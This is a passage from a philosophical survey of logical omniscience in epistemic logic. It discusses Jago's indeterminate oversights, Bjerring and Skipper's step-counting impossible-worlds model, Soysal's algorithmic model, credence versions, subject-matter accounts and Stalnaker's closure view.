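Jago accepts that every agent who is not omniscient misses some trivial consequence of what she knows. He calls such cases epistemic oversights. In a later book, *The Impossible* (2014), he describes them as "bizarre, but we know they must exist".

Jago considers whether people fall short of logical omniscience because they keep their beliefs in separate compartments. Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He never put the three beliefs together. Jago accepts this explanation of Lewis's mistake but not of ignorance in general. Someone working on a difficult proof may have all the premises in front of her, and may even have joined them into one long conjunction, and still not know whether the conclusion follows.

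His own answer is that oversights are always indeterminate. He compares them to the sorites paradox. Taking three sweets from a box at a party isn't greedy and taking a thousand is, but we cannot name the number at which greed begins. Similarly, the number theorist clearly knew the axioms and clearly did not know Fermat's Last Theorem. Her knowledge ended somewhere in the proof, but we could not properly say of any particular line that she knew everything needed to derive it and did not know the line itself.

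Jago builds this into his models by giving each agent a family of slightly different accessibility relations. A claim is determinately true if it holds on all of them. Suppose that on one relation an agent has two accessible worlds: the actual world, where p and q are true, and a partial world, where p and p → q are true but q is undecided. On this relation she does not know q. Another relation in the family leaves out the partial world, and on that one she does know q. So it is indeterminate whether she knows q.

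In general, if A is a trivial consequence of things an agent determinately knows, she never determinately fails to know A. A world where those things are true and A is false would be too easy to refute to be accessible, so A is either true or undecided at each accessible world. By construction, the family includes a relation that drops the impossible worlds where A is undecided. A is true at all the remaining worlds, so she knows A on that relation.

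Bjerring and Skipper object that the comparison with the sorites assumes what it should support. Unless we already accept that oversights are indeterminate, nothing stops us from identifying the line where someone's knowledge ends. Their counterexample is a simple artificial agent that believes only p₁, p₁ → p₂, p₂ → p₃ and so on, and can apply modus ponens just once. The only trivial consequence of its beliefs is p₂, so p₂ must be the one it misses, and its oversight is therefore determinate.

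Jago has a reply to the counterexample, because he does not restrict beliefs to sentences an agent has stored. His test for belief, which he admits is fallible, is whether an attentive agent would say yes if asked. The artificial agent would say yes to p₂, so by this test it already believes p₂. But this reply exposes him to another of Bjerring and Skipper's objections. Suppose we ask a competent agent about each trivial consequence of her beliefs in turn, and she says yes every time. By Jago's test she believes them all, but by the chain argument there must be at least one she did not believe.

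They say that she works out the answer when she hears the question, and they build a model of belief around this ability to infer. Indeterminacy limits what we can properly assert about her ignorance, but it doesn't explain how she manages to answer, because that depends on her own logical competence. This seems to be their most serious objection, and it would stand even if all oversights were indeterminate. Francesco Berto and Jago still appeal to indeterminacy in their book *Impossible Worlds* (2019), where they defend a very wide range of worlds and use vagueness to try to reconcile rationality with limited reasoning.

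## Adding reasoning steps, computation and subject matter (2015–2026)

If competence is an ability to infer, a model of competence has to represent inference as well as belief. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience* (Rasmussen 2015) gives the example of Mary, who sees that it is raining and knows that if it is raining, she should wear a rain jacket. She may not yet know that she should wear one, but she can infer this by modus ponens, which takes a little time.

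Rasmussen's logic assigns an amount of effort to each inference rule. An axiom for each rule states that anyone who knows the premises knows the conclusion after some application of the rule with that amount of effort. For example, someone who knows not-not-A and A → B can come to know "A and B" by removing the double negation, applying modus ponens and joining the results. The total effort is the sum of the effort for the three steps. The axioms don't refer to worlds, and they assume that the reasoner forgets nothing and that the facts stay the same while she thinks.

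### Counting steps

In 2019, Bjerring and Mattias Skipper, who had published the earlier paper as Rasmussen, added impossible worlds. They put no restrictions on these worlds and keep Hintikka's clause. They also introduce an operator, ⟨n⟩, which means "after some n steps of reasoning", where a step is one application of a rule from a fixed set R.

The operator works by enlarging worlds:

> An *n-expansion* of an impossible world w is an impossible world where everything true at w is true, and any other truth follows from the truths at w in at most n reasoning steps. The only n-expansion of a possible world is itself.

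An agent can believe A after n steps if we can replace each of her accessible worlds with an n-expansion of that world at which A is true.

Suppose modus ponens is the only rule and the agent has one accessible world, where only p, p → q and q → r are true.

| Steps allowed | Sentences the new world can add | Can she believe r? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | no |
| 1 | q | no |
| 2 | q and r | yes |

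One step is not enough for r, because she needs q first. Bjerring and Skipper's main theorem generalizes the example:

> Suppose the rules in R yield A from certain premises in n steps, and the agent can believe the first premise after m₁ steps, the second after m₂ steps, and so on. Then she can believe A after n + m₁ + m₂ + … steps.

For instance, if she can believe p after one step and p → q after two, she can believe q after four, because modus ponens adds one more step. If she already believes the premises, n steps are enough. The chain argument isn't a problem here, because she doesn't believe the easy consequences of her beliefs until she infers them.

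Bjerring and Skipper leave the choice of rules open, but the theorem needs classically valid rules if any possible worlds are accessible. Suppose the rule set R contains the fallacy of inferring p from p → q and q. At an accessible possible world where q is true and p is false, both premises are true. This world never expands, so the agent cannot come to believe p however often she applies the rule. So the model can represent fallacious reasoning only if all the relevant accessible worlds are impossible.

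The operator also doesn't always match what an agent can infer from her beliefs. Suppose she has two accessible worlds. Only p and p → q are true at one, and only s and s → q are true at the other. No sentence is true at both, so she believes nothing. Yet each world has a 1-expansion where q is true, so the model implies that she can believe q after one step. To infer q by cases, she would need to believe that one of the two cases holds, and she doesn't.

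A more important problem is how the model handles learning. On Hintikka's account, when the number theorist understands Wiles's proof, she rules out the world where the axioms in C are true and Fermat's Last Theorem, F, is false. In Bjerring and Skipper's model, she replaces that world with a larger one where F is true as well as not-F. She now believes F, because it is true at all her accessible worlds. But not-F is still true at one of them, so in the model she still leaves open that the theorem is false. Bjerring and Skipper deliberately don't settle how agents should respond to contradictions they uncover. To recover Hintikka's account of learning, they would have to add a rule for discarding worlds that contain such contradictions.

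The logic of public announcements suggests a simpler operation that does discard worlds. In that logic, announcing a sentence removes the worlds where it is false. For logical discoveries, we can similarly say that an agent who *realizes* that A loses every impossible world where A is not true and keeps all her possible worlds. If the number theorist realizes that F, she loses the impossible worlds where F is not true. She keeps the possible worlds where C is true, but F is true at those too, so she now knows F.

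This again makes learning a matter of ruling out worlds, but it treats realizing something as effortless. Fermat's Last Theorem is one realization away from the axioms it follows from, just as q is one realization away from p and p → q. The account therefore no longer distinguishes easy inferences from difficult ones, which reasoning steps were supposed to do.

### Computing within a time limit

Soysal (2023), in *An Algorithmic Impossible-Worlds Model of Belief and Knowledge*, measures difficulty by time. Each agent has an algorithm that takes a sentence and returns "yes", "no" or "?". A sentence must be true at every accessible world if the algorithm returns "yes" within a time limit, normally a few seconds, and true at none if it returns "no" within that limit. For knowledge, only correct answers constrain the accessible worlds.

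An agent therefore believes A if and only if her algorithm gives A a quick "yes". If it does, A is true at every accessible world by definition. If it does not, A is not true at the open world where exactly the sentences with a quick "yes" are true, and this world is accessible because it respects all the quick answers.

Soysal's example is Ola, who knows that her school has 6,299 students. She can order the right amount of school gear, but she can't answer when someone asks whether the number of students is prime. It is, but working that out would take her too long, so she doesn't know it. She does know that 38,624 is not prime, even if she has never thought about that number, because she can see at once that it is even.

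The time limit also blocks the chain argument. Suppose the limit is three seconds, and Ola needs two seconds to say yes to A, two to say yes to B, and one more to put them together. She believes A and she believes B, but she doesn't believe "A and B", because it takes her five seconds to reach it. Soysal can still require a competent agent to say yes *eventually* to any conjunction whose halves the agent would accept. This requirement doesn't lead to omniscience, because it constrains what the agent's algorithm would answer in the long run, not what the agent believes now.

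Soysal also considers a stronger requirement, that a competent agent never takes longer over half of a conjunction than over the whole. Such an agent would believe both halves of any conjunction she believes. But people who read a description of a politically active woman called Linda may be quicker to accept that she is a feminist bank teller than to accept one half of that claim. Soysal treats such cases as possible counterexamples.

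### Steps or seconds?

Soysal's first objection to counting steps is that it can miss beliefs people already have. Suppose someone believes that it is raining, and that the streets are wet if it is raining. When asked whether the streets are wet, she immediately says yes. On the step-based model, she may form this belief only when she hears the question. Soysal holds that this person believed it all along, because believing something is being disposed to act on it, and she was already disposed to avoid the puddles. This objection will not persuade anyone who thinks that a belief has to be stored before it can guide action.

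Her other objections don't depend on a theory of belief. One is that the length of a proof is a poor measure of its difficulty. An agent may give the conclusion of a very long proof at once because she remembers it, and may fail to find a very short proof because there are too many inferences to try. Another is that the operator ⟨n⟩ requires only that *some* chain of n steps leads to the answer, and nothing in the model ensures that the agent will find that chain when asked. She might try other rules first, or never think of applying modus ponens to the right pair of sentences.

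Bjerring and Skipper can partly answer the objection about length. When they extended their model to degrees of belief, they said that the choice of measure mattered little and that time or neural activity might be used instead of steps. But changing the measure does not help with the search for the steps. If an agent could solve a problem in two steps but would not find those steps in a week, she fails their own test of competence, which is whether she can answer at once. Soysal's model does better here because the time her algorithm takes includes search time.

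Soysal makes the same criticisms of a family of models by Anthia Solaki, Francesco Berto and Sonja Smets, in which agents can apply only the rules that are available to them and that they have the resources to use. She grants that these models might escape the problem about search, at least for single inferences, if the "available" rules are those an agent would quickly apply when prompted.

### What the worlds still explain

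If believing A means having an algorithm that quickly returns "yes" for A, it is not obvious why the model needs worlds. Earlier algorithmic models defined what an agent knows by the algorithm's output, and worlds played no role in that definition.

Soysal answers that keeping worlds preserves the account of learning as ruling out possibilities. When the number theorist's answer to F changes from "?" to "yes", the worlds where F is not true stop being accessible to her. Soysal rejects Halpern and Pucella's suggestion of making only one world accessible, the one where exactly the sentences with a "yes" are true, because there would then be nothing to rule out.

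She also wants a theory of belief that covers more than answers to questions. She uses Robert Stalnaker's examples of a chess player who finds the right move but cannot explain it, and an outfielder who runs to where the ball will land but could not say where that is. If the objects of belief are sets of worlds rather than sentences, an agent can show what she believes by acting in ways that would satisfy her desires at those worlds.

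Soysal's account of learning is an advantage over Bjerring and Skipper's model, but the worlds contribute less than this suggests. In Soysal's model, the list of quick "yes" answers determines what the agent believes. The list of quick "no" answers determines what she leaves open, because a sentence is true at some accessible world unless it gets a quick "no". As we saw with open worlds, a theory of worlds would have to improve on these two lists. Soysal relates the lists to each other, for example by requiring a competent agent to eventually answer "no" to A if and only if she would answer "yes" to not-A. But this is a requirement on algorithms, and we could impose it without mentioning worlds.

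Soysal's model also has a strange consequence for what agents leave open. If A is true at one accessible world and not-A at another, both are true together at a third. Halpern and Pucella's Alice, who wonders whether a large number is prime, should have some worlds where it is prime and others where it is not. On Soysal's definition, Alice also has worlds where the number is both prime and not prime. Soysal points this out herself and replies that Alice can still reject the single sentence "it is prime and it is not prime", and that a richer language could exclude the unwanted worlds.

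The argument from action is harder to assess. Soysal's open worlds include one where "this number is prime" is true and nothing else is. No sentence about the results of acting is true at that world, so it is unclear what would satisfy anyone's desires there. Also, no two sentences are true at exactly the same open worlds, so using sets of worlds instead of sentences as the objects of belief doesn't make those objects any less fine-grained.

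### Degrees of belief

The same techniques apply to credences, or degrees of belief. Standard probability theory requires an agent to be certain of every tautology and at least as confident of a conclusion as of a premise that entails it. The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that probabilities should respect only the possibilities an agent has not ruled out. Richard Pettigrew developed this idea in *Logical Ignorance and Logical Learning* (2021). In his account, an agent's credences have to be coherent over the worlds that are possible for her personally, and learning a logical fact removes some of those worlds.

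Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, object that Hacking's approach permits too much, because it does not require even the most trivial entailments to constrain what is personally possible. Hacking hoped to criticize bad reasoners by imagining a bookmaker, no better at logic than they are, who could still sell them bets that guarantee a loss. But as Ellery Eells pointed out, by this test anyone who has not noticed her own incoherence is rational.

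Skipper and Bjerring instead let an agent's credence in A be the total probability of the accessible worlds where A is true, and add the operator for reasoning steps. Suppose one world has probability 0.6 and only p and p → q are true there, while another has probability 0.4 and only p is true there. The agent is certain of p and has a credence of 0.6 in p → q, but her credence in q is 0. After one application of modus ponens, her credence in q can rise to 0.6, the lowest value the laws of probability allow given her credences in p and p → q. The laws of probability thus constrain what she can reach by reasoning, though her present credences may violate them.

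### Subject matter

People sometimes fail to know a consequence of what they know because they lack a concept, and in such cases more reasoning time would not help. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, adapt an example from Stalnaker about William III of England. He knew that England could avoid a war with France, but he had no concept of nuclear war. Adding "and either it can avoid a nuclear war with France or it cannot" to "England can avoid a war with France" produces a logically equivalent sentence, but it would be odd to say he knew the longer sentence.

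Their model uses only possible worlds, but it also gives each sentence a topic. "And", "or" and "not" add nothing to a topic. An agent is ignorant whether A if she does not grasp the topic of A, or if A is true at some accessible worlds and false at others.

This account handles the William III case but not difficult reasoning. An agent who grasps what all hundred simple sentences in the earlier tautology are about also grasps the tautology's topic. Since the tautology is true at every possible world, on this account she is not ignorant of whether it is true. The number theorist's problem was of this kind, because she fully understood what Fermat's Last Theorem was about.

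Adding impossible worlds helps to some extent. We can start with worlds like Levesque's and treat a subject matter as a question. When we ask whether someone knows A, we consider only accessible worlds that answer the question A is about. If we treat the theorem F as a simple sentence, it can be false at one of these worlds, while "F or not-F" is true at all of them. The number theorist then knows that the theorem is true or false without knowing which. She can also know A without knowing "A or B" if she has never considered the subject of B.

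The hundred-sentence tautology is still a problem. Any world that answers the question it raises has to make each of its hundred simple sentences either true or false, and because "and", "or" and "not" follow their usual rules there, the tautology is true at every such world. Adding subject matters makes Levesque's worlds so orderly that agents again know every tautology whose parts they understand, as they did in urn models.

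### Doing without impossible worlds

Stalnaker defends closure. In *Inquiry* (1984) he holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it and your other beliefs were true. Closure follows if the contents of beliefs are sets of possible worlds. When A entails B, the worlds where A is true are the same worlds where A and B are both true. As Soysal explains, anyone disposed to act in ways that suit those worlds thereby believes both A and B.

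Stalnaker then has to redescribe the apparent failures of closure, which he does in two ways. One is to treat ignorance of mathematics as ignorance about sentences. All necessary truths are true at the same possible worlds, so there is only one necessary proposition, and everyone believes it. In 1990 the number theorist did not know that the sentence "Fermat's Last Theorem is true" expresses this proposition. That is a contingent fact about words, since they mean something else at some possible worlds.

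But she knew what the words meant. The meanings of the words in the theorem and the rules for combining them determine which proposition it expresses. If she knew all these facts about language and her knowledge was closed, she also knew that the sentence expresses a necessary truth. Moving from numbers to sentences therefore changes the premises, but closure still implies that she knew the conclusion.

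Stalnaker's other explanation is that people's belief states are divided into parts. Each part is closed under entailment, but people may not combine what they believe in one part with what they believe in another. Deduction can teach us something by combining the parts. This fits Lewis's mistake about Nassau Street, and it might fit the number theorist too, if she never combined all the relevant facts about language. But Jago's objection to compartments also applies here, since she could have had all those facts in mind at once. To explain every such case, Stalnaker has to divide her belief state wherever she fails to draw a conclusion, and the divisions then record her failures without explaining them.

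Stalnaker later acknowledged, in a passage that Soysal quotes, that because of our computational limitations we may have the disposition that constitutes one belief but lack the one that would constitute belief in a deductive consequence of it. Ola, for example, can act on the fact that there are 6,299 students but not on the fact that this number is prime. Soysal replies that Stalnaker's own view of belief calls for a model where closure fails, and that impossible worlds let us keep his definition without accepting omniscience.

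Timothy Williamson raises a methodological objection in *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024). He compares much recent philosophy to fitting a curve through every data point, including the mistaken ones, which produces a curve that predicts badly. He argues that many intuitive judgements come from heuristics, quick rules of thumb that sometimes give wrong answers, and that philosophers have introduced distinctions finer than possible worlds allow in order to accommodate these errors.

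Belief reports show why this worry is serious. If someone understands a sentence and refuses to accept it, we usually conclude that she doesn't believe what it says. But "furze" and "gorse" name the same plant, and a person could learn both words without realizing this, so she would accept "furze is furze" and reject "furze is gorse". If we trust the inference here, we have to assign different contents even to synonyms. Otherwise, we need a reason to trust it when the number theorist declines to say whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true.

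Defenders of impossible worlds can reply that they have evidence besides such judgements. Mathematicians spent centuries looking for a proof of the theorem, and once they had one, they could use it to prove other things. Ola, likewise, cannot act on the primality of 6,299, however we report her beliefs. Any adequate theory has to explain these differences in behaviour, and a model with possible worlds and nothing else cannot.

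The charge of overfitting is still fair against unrestricted open worlds, which can match any finite list of beliefs. It is weaker against models that fix the rules and the number of steps, or the algorithm and the time limit, before looking at what an agent believes, because such models can turn out to be wrong. But the rules or the algorithm then provide the explanation, and a critic can adopt them without the impossible worlds. Soysal herself has developed similar algorithmic models that use only possible worlds, partly in joint work with Jens Kipper and Arc Kocurek.
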